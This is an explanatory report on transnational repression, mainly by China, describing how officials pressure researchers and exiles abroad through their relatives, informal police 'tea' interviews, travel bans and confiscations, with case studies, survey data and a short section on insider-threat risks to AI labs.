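# Coercion of researchers abroad through relatives, police and passports, and the risk to AI labs

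## What transnational repression is and why it reaches researchers

Transnational repression is a government's use of threats, violence, legal tools or surveillance against people outside its borders, usually its own nationals or members of its diaspora. Often the officials who carry it out never come near their target. In May 2020 Zhihao Kong, a Chinese graduate student in engineering at Purdue University in Indiana, posted an open letter on a dissident website praising the students who died in the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Within days officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, visited his parents, who rang him in tears and told him to stop or they would all be in trouble. Kong had agreed to speak at an online commemoration of the massacre and had joined the rehearsals on Zoom. He told ProPublica, for *Even on U.S. Campuses, China Cracks Down on Students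 Who Speak Out*, that his parents rang again three days before the event and he withdrew.

It is uncertain how the ministry knew about the rehearsals. That November, US prosecutors charged a Zoom security executive in China with helping ministry officers identify the American planners of Tiananmen anniversary events by monitoring rehearsals. Kong does not know whether he was a target in that case. American police could have done little about the visits, since it is not a crime in the United States for Chinese officers to pressure a couple in China.

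### Three definitions and what they leave out

Transnational repression has no official definition, according to *Transnational Repression* by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). Freedom House, an American organisation that researches political rights and democracy, did much to popularise the term from 2021 on. Its definition is "governments reaching across borders to silence dissent among diasporas and exiles", and its examples range from assassination and abduction to the intimidation of families. *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, presents that definition alongside two others. OHCHR uses the term for acts by a state, or someone acting on its behalf, to "deter, silence or punish" dissent, criticism or human rights work directed at that state from abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's definition, in *Transnational Repression (TNR)*,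 is broader and covers foreign governments reaching beyond their borders to "harm, intimidate, threaten, harass, or coerce individuals".

Definitions of transnational repression differ on whether the target must be a current or former national of the country responsible. Human Rights Watch's *We Will Find You* limits the term to what governments do to their own nationals or former nationals, while the Justice Department's definition refers to "individuals", who could be of any nationality. The Congressional Research Service notes the disagreement but does not settle it. The difference matters less for researchers, because "former nationals" covers scientists who have naturalised elsewhere.

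The purpose of the pressure matters much more. Freedom House, OHCHR and Human Rights Watch all tie the term to dissent. To find out what a chemist's laboratory is working on, a security officer might visit her brother, even if she has never written about politics. The same kind of pressure worked on Kong, but those three definitions do not cover her. The opening sentence of the Justice Department's definition covers her if read literally, but its list of typical victims consists of dissidents, journalists, political opponents, minorities and exile communities, not scientists.

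What happens to the chemist is usually called espionage, which makes her a possible threat to her employer rather than a person who needs protection. ChinaFile describes a worry among US intelligence officials that Chinese people, or people with family in China, might be unable to refuse if Beijing asked them to gather intelligence. China's government also treats the coercion of scholars as espionage, though it has an interest in accusing other countries of it. In May 2024 the Ministry of State Security accused foreign agencies of intimidating Chinese scholars on trips abroad into stealing state secrets, according to *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

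Human rights organisations document cases involving critics and their families, while counterintelligence services look for stolen secrets. A researcher who came under pressure but said nothing political and gave nothing away would probably appear in neither set of records. Freedom House counted 1,375 incidents between 2014 and 2025, but its count covers only physical acts, not individual threats to relatives.

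### Silence, return, information

An officer who has a researcher's parents within reach can demand that she keep quiet, come back, or supply information or her own work.

In Kong's case, the aim was silence. Chinese authorities also want people they are pursuing to return, and they call achieving this without extradition "persuasion to return", which often means pressuring the family. Governments also get people back with the host country's help. Human Rights Watch found that in July 2017 Egyptian authorities detained dozens of Uyghur students at China's request and forced at least 12 of them to go back. (Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in north-west China.) Governments demand information too, and these demands may look modest. In *Addressing Transnational Repression on Campuses in the United States* (2024), Yana Gorokhovskaia and Grady Vaughan of Freedom House describe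 an anonymised case in which an embassy asked a graduate student to report what her compatriots said in a small seminar on human rights.

The same pressure through relatives is used both to recruit informants and to silence activists. The clearest evidence comes from Paris, where one caller approached two Uyghur men within a week, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). On 15 January 2026 a man who claimed to be an official from Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, rang Abdurahman Tohti, a refugee whose parents, wife and sister are serving prison terms of 20 to 25 years. The caller wanted Tohti to monitor the European Uyghur Institute, and offered to let him speak to his family and even reunite with them abroad. Four days later the same man rang Mirkamel Tourghoun, a musician and film-maker, and offered him a return to China and a meeting with his parents if he gave up his activism.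 Tourghoun recorded his call and published it, while the evidence for the other call is Tohti's own account.

All three demands came up in the conversations that Sulaiman Gu, a chemistry student at the University of Georgia, had with a Chinese police officer in January 2018. The officer warned him to avoid subjects such as Xinjiang and Tibet, urged him to inform on democracy activists in the United States, and told him that informing would make it easier for him to come home. Gu and a friend in Australia, whom the officer had harassed for years, were posing as frightened dissidents who wanted to return to China, hoping to find out whether a blacklist of students existed. The episode shows what one officer proposed to someone he believed was a frightened student, but not how often officers seek out students. The evidence is good because Gu kept recordings and messages, and ProPublica later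 saw the texts. After Radio Free Asia's *China's Secret Police 'Recruit Students as Agents' to Spy on Activists Overseas* made the story public, Gu said, the authorities harassed his family and froze a property in his name worth more than $300,000.

### Why distance does not protect

A state that cannot reach someone who has moved abroad can still reach what she left behind, most obviously her parents. On 11 February 2026 a Hong Kong court convicted Kwok Yin-sang, aged 68, of a national security offence that carries up to seven years in prison. He had tried to cancel an insurance policy that he had opened for his daughter Anna when she was two. Anna Kwok is a democracy activist in the United States. Hong Kong offers a bounty for her arrest, and the law forbids financial dealings with an "absconder". According to Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong* (2026), this was the first time the city's authorities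 had convicted a relative over an exile's peaceful advocacy.

A state can also seize the property of people abroad and cancel any passport they still hold from it. Hong Kong authorities confiscated HK$800,000 from the former legislator Ted Hui, who lives in Australia, and his family, and have cancelled the passports of 13 exiled activists.

A foreign passport removes that last lever but not the others. One academic whom Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan interviewed is a US citizen at a US college, and police in Indian Kashmir still visited her family. She has not gone back to India for fieldwork. Naturalised citizens are most exposed when they visit home, and scientists do so for work as well as to see family. Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist, studied the seismic traces of North Korean nuclear tests with US federal money and, according to colleagues, never did classified work. In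 November 2024 he visited relatives in China and lectured at two universities, and officers arrested him at Beijing airport as he was leaving. He was still in detention, facing trial for espionage, when the Committee of Concerned Scientists published *U.S. Seismologist Detained by China for Alleged Espionage Charges* (2026) in July. Nothing in the committee's letter suggests that anyone had asked Chen to work for China, so his case is evidence of the danger of travel, not of recruitment.

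The closer parallel to recruitment during a visit is a group of Uyghur Australians whom Human Rights Watch interviewed for *Australia* (2026). Three of them, none an activist, had travelled to Xinjiang on Australian passports. Their relatives first had to ask the local authorities for permission. Another man said the authorities had interrogated him more than a dozen times, once for over seven hours, and had asked for the addresses and telephone numbers of prominent Uyghurs.

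This coercion depends on the state knowing what a person does abroad, which has become easy to find out. Yang Wang, a student at Florida State University, posted a link on the Chinese messaging app WeChat to a US congressional hearing about Uyghurs. Twenty days later, he said, police visited his family. The only dependable defence is to give up the relationship that the officers exploit. Chuangchuang Chen, a law student in New York, told ProPublica that he kept contact with his family to a minimum to protect them and had not seen them for nine years.

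### Needing emigrants and fearing them

Most governments that fear their emigrants still let people leave, because they rely on the money that workers send home or the skills that students acquire. But once abroad, those emigrants can organise against the government. The Congressional Research Service, following the scholar Gerasimos Tsourapas, calls this the "illiberal paradox". Repression across borders is a way for these governments to allow emigration and still keep control over the people who leave.

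China's dependence on foreign training is unusually large. *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive*, from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that by official figures 7.43 million Chinese students completed their studies abroad between 1978 and 2024, and 6.44 million of them returned. Most needed no threat to return. Xinhua's examples went back for markets, grants and start-up money, and one, a brain-computer interface researcher at Harvard, had met a delegation from Hangzhou that travelled to Boston to see him. The authorities do restrict travel where they judge the knowledge too valuable to let out, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that they now do so for staff at some private AI firms.

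Tsourapas framed the paradox around political activism, which explains why a state would want Kong quiet. It explains less well why a state would press the chemist, who has no politics. To explain that, one has to add a second motive, the wish to have what she knows. Documents leaked from Jinan University in Guangzhou illustrate this motive. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, report that a research centre there used LinkedIn, patent records and social media to locate more than 12,000 people in the world's chip industry, picked out about 440 ethnic Chinese among them, and cut the list to 11 "leading talents". The documents recommend approaching such people through hometown, alumni and professional associations, and tracking them over the long term. Being on the list implies no wrongdoing, and Feng and Tatlow could not reach the people they found named there.

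### The agencies and the recruiter's list

The Jinan centre works for the United Front Work Department, the Chinese Communist Party body that wins over and directs people and groups outside the Party, including Chinese communities abroad. According to the US State Department, it also oversees the Chinese students' associations at foreign universities, many of which spend much of their time helping newcomers find a room. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and does domestic intelligence work, while the Ministry of State Security is the civilian spy agency. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, collected testimony from targets of Chinese pressure around the world and found that officers of both ministries were among those who had intimidated them and their families. Press reports do not always distinguish the two ministries. Radio Free Asia said the "state security police"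 had approached Gu, while ProPublica said the officer belonged to the Ministry of Public Security.

Counterintelligence officers use the acronym MICE for the reasons people spy: money, ideology, coercion and ego. ProPublica's account of informants on American campuses gives a similar list of money, ambition, fear and sincere patriotism. Pressure through relatives is a form of coercion, but officers seldom rely on coercion alone. Gu's officer mixed warnings with promises of a better life for his family, and Tohti's caller made no explicit threat in the words Human Rights Watch quotes. The Jinan recommendations consist entirely of inducements. The list is not a reason to suspect every student of being a recruit. James Millward, a historian at Georgetown University and a critic of Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang, told ProPublica that most Chinese students just want to get their education and get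 on with their business.

AI labs face this risk because they employ researchers from the states that use these methods, and what those researchers know is mostly code. A former White House cyber official pointed out in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a recipient can use stolen code far faster than stolen chip designs. The same article lists employees "pressured into spying by their authoritarian home countries" among the insider threats to AI companies. In April 2026, Senator Banks's office published letters asking nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how they guard against Chinese espionage and manage insider threats.

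## How pressure through relatives works, step by step

Pressure on a family usually builds in stages. Officials choose a target abroad, find the relatives and approach them. The relatives pass on a message, the target learns what the officials want, and the officials raise or relax the pressure depending on the answer. The stages can overlap, and officers may repeat the later ones for years. Most of the evidence comes from dissidents, accounts of the pursuit of alleged fugitives, and instructions that Chinese agencies wrote for their staff. Scientists appear in this evidence mostly at the first stage, when officials list people whose knowledge they want.

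### Choosing the target

Dissidents usually draw attention to themselves. In February 2025 Carmen Lau, a former Hong Kong district councillor living in Britain, joined a protest in London. Two days later Hong Kong's national security police took in her aunt and uncle and held them for about five hours, according to *China Targets*, an investigation by ICIJ and its media partners.

Scientists are also easy to find because they publish papers, file patents and describe their jobs online. The Jinan University centre used such material to narrow more than 12,000 chip professionals down to its 11 "leading talents". Its staff selected people by ancestry, not citizenship, and Taiwan was a major target. In a profile of a senior employee of a Taiwanese company, the staff noted that he had "demonstrated a positive attitude" towards mainland chip firms. Feng and Tatlow report that the staff also mapped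 his professional contacts, who include executives at two Chinese companies.

The compilers recommend inducements rather than threats. They suggest introducing people to specialised Chinese firms that need their skills, and tailoring the offer to each person. Feng and Tatlow describe contacts who are colleagues and business acquaintances, not parents.

The list could still be useful to officials who use other methods. According to many files in the wider collection, senior officials have read particular documents, and the Ministry of State Security's Guangdong branch is among the frequent readers. Feng and Tatlow could not confirm this. If it is true, an agency whose officers visit relatives had access to work by an office that recommends courting people. Nobody has shown that the agency used the list to pressure people through their relatives.

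Chinese police were tracking people abroad for political reasons long before this. ICIJ reviewed a 2004 police textbook from Guangdong that includes advice on "overseas research". It recommends long-term, carefully targeted work to identify people and organisations outside China that plot, direct or finance activities against the country's stability. The Jinan centre took a similarly long-term approach to people who were of interest only because they knew about chips.

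### Finding the relatives

A government that keeps good records on its population seldom has trouble finding a person's relatives. *Chasing Fox Hunt*, a 2024 study by Harth and Chen for the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, quotes a Shanghai police officer who compared a fugitive to a kite: "Even though he is abroad, the string is held in China." The officer said the police could always find the fugitive through his family.

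Jiang Shengda, a Beijing-born artist who now leads a small group of Chinese activists in Paris, learned at 18 how much the police can know about a person. They arrested him after he had briefly joined an exile democracy party, and he discovered that their file on him contained private emails and comments by a primary-school teacher. For some groups, officers also record family links in advance. Adrian Zenz, who studies leaked documents from Xinjiang, found that Chinese security officers keep a database of people linked to the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, and of their relatives.

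Other governments do this less thoroughly. *Going after the family*, by Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy, draws on 246 interviews with activists from Syria, Iran, Egypt and Libya living abroad. It points out that a government has to know who is active abroad and where their family lives, so one that has lost control of part of its territory will find this pressure harder to apply. Officials can fill gaps in what they know during routine paperwork. A Syrian activist recalled that when relatives came to a public office, officials would ask what their son was doing abroad and would not accept a vague answer.

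### The approach

Police in China have written about these visits as good practice. About 330,000 people from Qingtian, a county in Zhejiang province, live abroad in 128 countries and regions. In 2019 the county's police published an account of their overseas work in the journal of Zhejiang Police College. According to Chinascope, a website that summarises Chinese sources in English, they described two battlefields, one at home and one abroad. The work at home included visiting the relatives of overseas "stability maintenance" targets, a term that usually means political activists. The force's chief, Yan Huarong, gave a milder description in a speech, saying that the service stations it was opening abroad would help people settle disputes and renew driving licences, according to a Der Spiegel report reposted by Yerepouni News.

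The most authoritative written guidance concerns people whom China wants back. It comes from the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption agency, which in 2018 published an interpretation of article 52 of the National Supervision Law. The commission lists five ways to deal with a suspect abroad:

- extradition under a treaty or by reciprocity
- repatriation, in which the host state removes the person under its immigration laws
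- prosecution in the host state, with evidence that China supplies
- persuasion to return
- "irregular measures", meaning kidnapping, or luring the person to a place where an arrest is possible

The commission admits that kidnapping and luring can break the host country's laws, but says officials rarely use them. It describes persuasion as "ideological and political work" in which officials should reason with the suspect, appeal to emotion, explain the law and hold out the prospect of a lighter punishment. Accounts of how officials do this also mention relatives, whom the definition leaves out. In January 2015 a senior anti-corruption prosecutor said that 36 of 49 suspects who had come back and surrendered did so after officials had worked on them, their families and other important contacts. Safeguard Defenders estimates that persuasion accounts for more than 90 per cent of forced returns.

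The instructions for dealing with dissidents are more explicit about families. A police presentation of 84 slides, leaked from Tekes County in Xinjiang and dated 2013, lists 18 methods for controlling "key individuals", the police term for people they consider a threat. One is the "emotional influence of kinship". According to the slides, parents and children can influence each other, and a wife can talk her husband out of taking risks. Affectionate work on the family "kills two birds with one stone", because it can sway the target and also keep his relatives from joining him. ICIJ compared the slides with its interviewees' experiences and with secretly recorded interrogations, and found that officers now use similar methods on people overseas. Because the slides are a domestic manual from one county, this resemblance doesn't show that anyone abroad is working from them.

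Officials also prefer persuasion because it keeps foreign courts out. Harth and Chen retell a case from Chinese official sources in which prosecutors from Yueyang, in Hunan, were looking for a former hospital finance official who had gone to France. They decided against using Interpol because her arrest and transfer would then have fallen under the extradition rules between the two countries. Instead they traced her with technical surveillance and help from civic groups. After long contact with her daughter and son-in-law, they got her to meet them in France, and she went back and surrendered. She was accused of an ordinary financial offence and received a short sentence with probation, but no French judge had looked at the evidence before she left.

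The first meetings with relatives are often polite. Yang Zhanqing, an anti-discrimination campaigner, moved to the United States in 2017. From April 2020, state security officers in Henan approached his father, aunt and cousin, and asked which school he went to, how many family members were with him, and when he would come back. The cousin signed a promise not to discuss the interview, so Yang learned about two later summonses only from the cousin's social media posts. His father knew little about his work except that it had something to do with legal aid. The officers were friendly at first, but later told the father that his son was anti-China and that the grandchildren would not be able to go to college. Yang gave this account to Zhang and Gardner (2023) for *Families in Fear*, a Safeguard Defenders study of penalties on relatives.

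The person abroad may not know this is happening. For months before Xi Jinping's visit to Paris in May 2024, plain-clothes officers visited Jiang Shengda's parents or made them come to teahouses and private restaurant rooms. His parents did not tell him until a few days before the visit because they had not wanted to worry him.

### The message and the demand

The simplest way to deliver the message is a phone call from a parent. On the day Jiang was due to speak at a demonstration in Paris, his mother called repeatedly, though it was late at night in Beijing. He believed the police were making her call, and he didn't answer. In other cases, police join the call. A Chinese activist in Australia who ran an online account making fun of Xi said police video-called her at least twice, with her father present, to warn her to stop.

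Nuria Zyden, a Uyghur living in Dublin, had not heard from her mother for ten years. After Zyden attended a World Uyghur Congress meeting in Sarajevo in October 2024, her mother called her on a WeChat number that, she said, a local foreign affairs officer in Kashgar had supplied. Her mother asked why she had gone to the meeting. In January an officer called Zyden directly. He told her to relax, and it seemed to her that he wanted to appear to be her family's protector.

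Officials can also bring the relative to the target. In June 2023 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted three men of interstate stalking over a campaign to make a former Chinese official and his wife, who lived in New Jersey, return to China. The campaign was part of Operation Fox Hunt, which the Ministry of Public Security launched in 2014 to bring back people it accuses of economic crimes. According to prosecutors, the organisers flew the man's elderly father from China in April 2017 to warn his son what would happen to the family if he stayed. They did not know the son's address, so a private detective followed him home after he met his father. In September 2018 two men went to the house and left a note promising that his wife and children would be all right if he went back and spent ten years in prison. American prosecutors could bring this case because much of the campaign took place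 in the United States, unlike the visits to Zhihao Kong's parents.

What officials want from the person abroad affects how they use the family. Fiona Adamson and Gerasimos Tsourapas call the practice "coercion by proxy", meaning that a state punishes or threatens someone on its own territory in order to repress someone outside it. Their essay appears in a Freedom House collection edited by Schenkkan, Linzer and colleagues (2020), *Perspectives on "Everyday" Transnational Repression in an Age of Globalization*. They distinguish four purposes:

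- Punishment is retribution for something the target has done. Egyptian authorities arrested the brother of the activist Wael Ghonim a few days after Ghonim refused an embassy request to keep quiet or work with them.
- Deterrence uses the threat of punishment to prevent an act. North Korea sends married workers with children to Qatar and keeps their families at home, so that the workers will not defect.
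- Compellence uses the threat to make the target do something, which can include stopping an activity. A Uyghur factory worker in the Netherlands said that in 2014 Chinese police made his brother ring him, then took over the call and told him to provide information on other Uyghurs there or they would take his brother.
- Control is the cumulative effect of the other three on a whole community, whose members begin to censor themselves without any individual threat.

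One act can serve several of these purposes. The arrest of Ghonim's brother punished Ghonim and warned other Egyptians abroad who heard about it.

The difference between deterrence and compellence matters most for a researcher. Someone deterred from speaking at a rally complies by doing nothing, so the officer need not call again, but someone compelled to supply information must comply repeatedly and needs a way to send what she collects. This probably makes compellence more work for the officer and gives the target and her employer more chances to notice and interrupt it.

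There is little evidence of scientists being forced to act through threats to their relatives. Adamson and Tsourapas quote a claim by Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, that Chinese spy services threaten families whose children do not come back from America with intellectual property. They name no family that this happened to.

### Raising the pressure

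When the person abroad refuses, the officials usually turn back to the family. Harth and Chen describe this happening to a woman they call Li Qingqing, who had left Fujian province to run a restaurant in Phnom Penh. Police from her home township asked her to return. She had committed no crime, but the officers told her this did not matter because she was living in one of nine countries that China associates with telephone fraud. After she had refused for weeks, they put her on a list of fraud suspects and threatened to cut off her mother's water and electricity. A few days later her mother rang her in tears. Someone had sprayed "house of telecom fraud" on the mother's home for the whole township to see, with a police notice beside it, and the village committee had summoned the mother and given her a deadline to persuade her daughter. Harth and Chen do not know whether Li went back.

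Local governments announced such penalties openly. In July 2022 the city of Wenchang, in Hainan, published the names and photographs of residents it believed were in northern Myanmar illegally and gave them until 10 August to report to the police. If they did not, their parents, spouses and children would lose some welfare benefits, including medical insurance, and the children might have trouble enrolling in school. Elsewhere the penalties included restrictions on bank loans and new housing. The Chinese newspaper Southern Weekend estimated that officials had issued more than 110 such announcements.

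In December 2023, after complaints from citizens, the Legislative Affairs Commission of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, part of China's legislature, concluded that only the offender can bear responsibility for an offence and that these notices were inconsistent with the constitution. The commission cannot revoke a regulation, and its conclusion covered only the campaign against fraud. It is unlikely to have changed much for police who put pressure on dissidents' families, because they already had no legal basis for doing so.

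The usual penalties are best documented for families of human rights defenders. Zhang and Gardner found about 50 cases between 2015 and 2022 by interviewing more than a dozen defenders and reviewing media reports. They group the penalties into loss of freedom, income, education and shelter; bans on leaving the country; and physical violence. Many of the cases concern people detained inside China, not people abroad, but the methods are the same.

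The police can easily put pressure on relatives at work because they can act through an employer. After the independent journalist Gao Yu tweeted about the Covid pandemic, her son lost his job, and his employer told him that the police had ordered it. Yang Zhanqing's father, about 70, worked as a cleaner and security guard for a property company in Henan and lived on its premises. In October 2020 his boss gave him 24 hours to pack and leave. His own house was uninhabitable, so he went to stay with Yang's aunt, and the state security officers followed him there. He has since been in hospital several times with heart problems. He now believes that what his son does must be illegal, and the two find it hard to talk.

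Police have also applied pressure through schools and landlords. In 2016 they followed the wife of the detained lawyer Wang Quanzhang and her three-year-old son to a kindergarten in Beijing, and the school withdrew the place it had just given him. He did not start kindergarten until May 2018. Yuan Shanshan, the wife of another lawyer, lost one home after another with three children, the youngest a baby. In 2020 she won limited damages over one eviction, which the landlord admitted city enforcement officers had asked for. Such admissions are rare, and Zhang and Gardner found that in most cases the family has to infer the reason from the timing and its relationship to the target. The activist Wu Gan's father spent about two years in detention on charges that the authorities then dropped, and he considered himself a hostage.

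ICIJ and its partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries, and half said that police or state security officers had intimidated and interrogated their relatives at home at least once. Several said this happened shortly after they took part in a protest or public event. ICIJ had looked for people whom the Chinese authorities had targeted, mostly for their criticism, so this share can't be applied to Chinese people abroad in general. China's embassy in Washington told ICIJ that allegations of transnational repression are "groundless".

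Middle Eastern governments use similar penalties. Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy list five: physical harm and confinement, threats and harassment, forced participation in propaganda, the loss of jobs and other resources, and travel bans. Iranian state television put the sister of the women's rights campaigner Masih Alinejad on air in prime time to criticise her. Egyptian officials prevented one activist's relatives from getting identity cards, so they could not work legally. Interviewees said officials often combined several methods, and the interviewees could not predict when the pressure would rise. They therefore reacted to everything that might happen, not to any particular threat.

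### How people abroad respond

The 246 interviews come from three projects. One dealt with Libyans and Syrians in the United States and Britain who mobilised during the uprisings of 2011. The others dealt with Iranian, Syrian and Egyptian activists in exile, mostly in Europe and Turkey. The three researchers compared their material afterwards, found the same threat to relatives throughout, and then looked for what distinguished the people who gave in from those who did not. They settled on the "will", which is commitment to a political cause, and the "way", which is social capital in the host country, such as a public following, contacts in parliament or an organisation that will speak up for its staff.

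People with little commitment and few connections went silent. A Libyan-Canadian woman said that her father had forbidden her to discuss Gaddafi online or with her friends because of the family at home. People who avoided anything political also tended to stay silent, because they never met the organisations that could have supported them. People with strong commitment and many connections fought back in public. Most interviewees had the commitment but not the connections, and they looked for a compromise. Some worked behind the scenes or covered their faces at protests. A British-Libyan doctor refused to appear on Al-Jazeera and organised humanitarian aid anonymously. Others cut ties with their families or pretended to.

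Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy say that their sample is not statistically representative. Almost everyone in it became an activist at some point, so people who fell silent for good are largely missing. Applying the pattern to scientists requires further guesswork. If an officer asks a chemist about her laboratory, she has no movement to support her and may have no cause that she would put before her brother's safety. By the study's reasoning, she would be more likely to give in than most of its interviewees, unless her employer provided some of the support that activists get from their organisations.

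Another response is to go home, which a study of people living abroad could hardly capture. Mihriay Erkin was a Uyghur researcher at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan and the niece of Abduweli Ayup, a well-known activist and scholar in exile. In the months before she went home, she repeatedly urged him to give up his activism, and he is convinced that she did so because the authorities were pressuring her family. She then returned to Xinjiang because of pressure on her parents, after telling a friend that she felt morally bound to stand by them and that she might die. She died in detention just over a year later. Harth and Chen take much of this from an anonymous source who spoke to Radio Free Asia. Hers is a documented case of a scientist giving way to pressure through her relatives, but nothing in it suggests that anyone wanted her research. Uyghurs abroad regard the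 case as an attempt to intimidate her uncle.

### When the pressure fails

No one can say how often people resist because, as Zhang and Gardner point out, the stories that become public are mostly from the few on whom intimidation did not work. Harth and Chen found reports outside Chinese official sources of 49 people who went back against their will and 38 who avoided it, but those reports have the same bias. Cases where the pressure failed still help explain what the officials depend on.

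Threats against relatives depend first on a channel to the target. An officer has to be able to tell her what he wants, and she has to believe that he will act on her answer. Some of the activists whom Moss, Michaelsen and Kennedy interviewed tried to cut that channel without losing their families. An Iranian editor shouted on the telephone that his work was none of his father's business, so that anyone listening would hear. His father told the agents that he had asked his son to stop but that his son would not listen. The editor thought this helped to some extent. Others stopped all direct contact. A Syrian journalist who reached Europe in 2018 had not sent his family in Damascus any direct messages, and heard about them every week from an aunt in Saudi Arabia.

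Breaking off contact does not stop officials from punishing relatives. Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist, publicly cut ties with his family when he left the city in 2020. Three years later the authorities put a bounty on him, and police questioned his parents, his brother and then his sister-in-law. Vicky Xu, a China-born journalist in Australia who exposed abuses by the Chinese authorities, decided to cut off everyone she knew in China. By then the police had interrogated one of her close friends about a dozen times and searched the friend's phone for information on her.

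Publicity works by making the pressure more damaging to the government, and the results are mixed. An Egyptian human rights defender in Germany, whose father the police had arrested, promised to use his contacts among German politicians and journalists to make everything public. The pressure on his family eased for a while but increased again after he took part in public events and met European officials. The Egyptian YouTuber Abdullah el-Sherif had a large enough following that the *New York Times* and Human Rights Watch took up the case of his imprisoned brothers, but this did not free them.

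The BBC's Persian service is the best example of an employer resisting on behalf of its staff. In an internal survey in 2017, 85 of its Iranian journalists, more than half the staff, said the authorities had interrogated relatives in Iran because of the journalists' reporting. In one case officials held a journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days to force the journalist into an interrogation over Skype. Private letters to Iranian officials had no effect, according to an editor in Britain, so managers went public. The BBC filed a complaint with the United Nations, and the secretary-general expressed concern. The editor conceded that media organisations could do little to make Iran stop, but said they could offer psychological support and show staff that they were not alone. Another Iranian editor said colleagues had learned not to step back, because the authorities would think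 they had found a weak spot.

Officials sometimes let the matter drop for reasons of their own, then take it up again. In Paris, Jiang Shengda ignored his mother's calls and told the crowd about the threats. That same night officers had demanded that his father come out and meet them, and had warned him that any embarrassment to the "big leader" would be hard for them to handle. The threats stopped abruptly after Xi's visit but began again in March 2025. Officers bought his father a drink in a Beijing café and said that Jiang should stop working with "Teacher Li", an artist in Italy whose X account publishes news that China censors. Their demands were different each time, and they kept pressuring the family despite Jiang's earlier defiance. Jiang still did not comply, though other members of his group left after police pressured their relatives in the same way.

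Getting the relatives out of the country is the surest way to end the pressure, but it is also what officials are best able to prevent. Xie Fang, who had settled in the United States with her husband, a former Shanghai bookseller, went back in 2022 to see her sick mother. Police stopped her from leaving and told her that she could go only if her husband flew back to China. He stayed in the United States, and they let her leave in May 2023. The activist Liu Sifang waited longer for his wife and young son. They lost their flat in southern China in 2020, and the authorities repeatedly prevented them from joining him in the United States before they got out at the end of 2022.

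## Police invitations to "tea" and other informal interviews

In Chinese slang, someone is "invited to tea" when the police or state security informally summon them to a conversation that is not an arrest and usually leaves no record. The phrase was literally true for Jiang Shengda's parents, whom officers took to teahouses before Xi's visit to Paris. Much of the pressure on researchers takes place in such conversations, and outsiders learn what the officers said only if someone who was there talks about it.

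### What happens at tea

Chinese internet users have used the expression since about 2007, according to Global Voices, an international network of bloggers. They often put it in the passive, *bei hecha*, which Popula's *Tour of Babel He Cha* (2019) renders as "being tea-ed". Cao's *Drinking Tea with the State Security Police* (2012) describes a typical case. At least two officers turn up at someone's home or workplace, or telephone to fix an appointment that the person is not free to decline. The talk, at which tea may not be served, usually takes place in a police station but can also be in a secluded office at a workplace or school.

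The officers often wear plain clothes and, Cao found, seldom show identification unless someone insists. When one man's wife asked to see a warrant, officers told her there wasn't one, threatened to use force and added, "You are in China."

The questions usually concern whatever drew the officers' attention. Police read one blogger, whose essay China Digital Times published in translation, her tweets aloud and scolded her for following celebrities on Twitter. In the mildest cases the person goes home with a warning, but the talk can also turn into an interrogation and then a full investigation. Sometimes the officers also want a written promise, such as the one Yang Zhanqing's cousin signed not to discuss his interview.

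### How tea differs from a summons

Under Chinese criminal procedure, police who formally summon a suspect may question them for up to 12 hours, or 24 if the case is especially serious and complex and requires detention or arrest. They may not issue consecutive summonses to keep the suspect in custody. An invitation to tea is not a summons, so in practice these limits don't restrain police, who can talk to someone for a whole day or call them back every few weeks.

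The Chinese magazine *So Rock* advised its readers to refuse such invitations, in an article that China Digital Times excerpted. It argued that the police have no power to summon an ordinary citizen, in writing or orally, unless they have registered a case or the person is committing an offence at that moment. That may be right in law, but the argument would not have helped the woman who asked for a warrant.

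The authorities have since made refusal look riskier. In January 2024 the Ministry of State Security used the slang itself in a list of ten situations that could get someone invited for a "cup of tea", according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of State Security adopts 'Invitation for Tea' slang*. One of them, the South China Morning Post reported, is refusing to cooperate in an espionage investigation. The tenth covers "acts other than espionage that endanger national security", which Radio Free Asia's *10 offenses that could lead to getting hauled in to ‘drink tea’* calls a catch-all. A scientist working abroad would find it hard to be sure that nothing on the list applied to her.

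The lack of paperwork also makes the conversation hard to prove. Someone who has been to tea has no document to show an employer or a consulate, and no decision to appeal.

### On a visit home

The only study that measures how common these interviews are is *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2020). In the spring of 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed a questionnaire to 1,967 social scientists who study China at institutions in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Of the 562 who completed it, 51, or about 9 per cent, said the authorities had interviewed them in the previous ten years, and 12 per cent said officials had contacted a Chinese colleague or friend about their work.

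Visa trouble was less common. About 5 per cent had difficulty getting a visa, six people reported an outright refusal, and 12 believed that China had blacklisted them. Difficulty and refusal are hard to tell apart because consulates often neither issue the visa nor formally deny it.

The interviews varied a great deal. One researcher had to "update" the local police over lunch or tea every three or four months. Another spent about two hours at a Chinese university with four men from the "National Security Bureau". The men were fairly friendly and asked about the scholar's friends, including their professional details and research interests, while two of them took notes. Officers held a third scholar in a hotel for three days and asked mainly about the scholar's studies and research abroad. They threatened to stop the scholar from leaving or entering the mainland unless the scholar cooperated.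 The scholar pretended to agree, then told their university and the police after leaving.

Those last two accounts are the closest in the survey to a scientist being questioned about her colleagues and her work. Such accounts are rare. Only 14 people reported temporary detention or physical intimidation, and Greitens and Truex found no sign in 2018 that the authorities regularly made overt threats against the families of international scholars.

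The authorities had interviewed a smaller share of the Chinese citizens in the survey than of the other respondents (5.8 per cent against 9.5), but a slightly larger share of the Chinese citizens said that officials had pressed them to cooperate (7.2 per cent against 5.5). These differences may be due to chance, because the percentages imply that the survey included only about 70 Chinese citizens, and each percentage for them represents four or five people.

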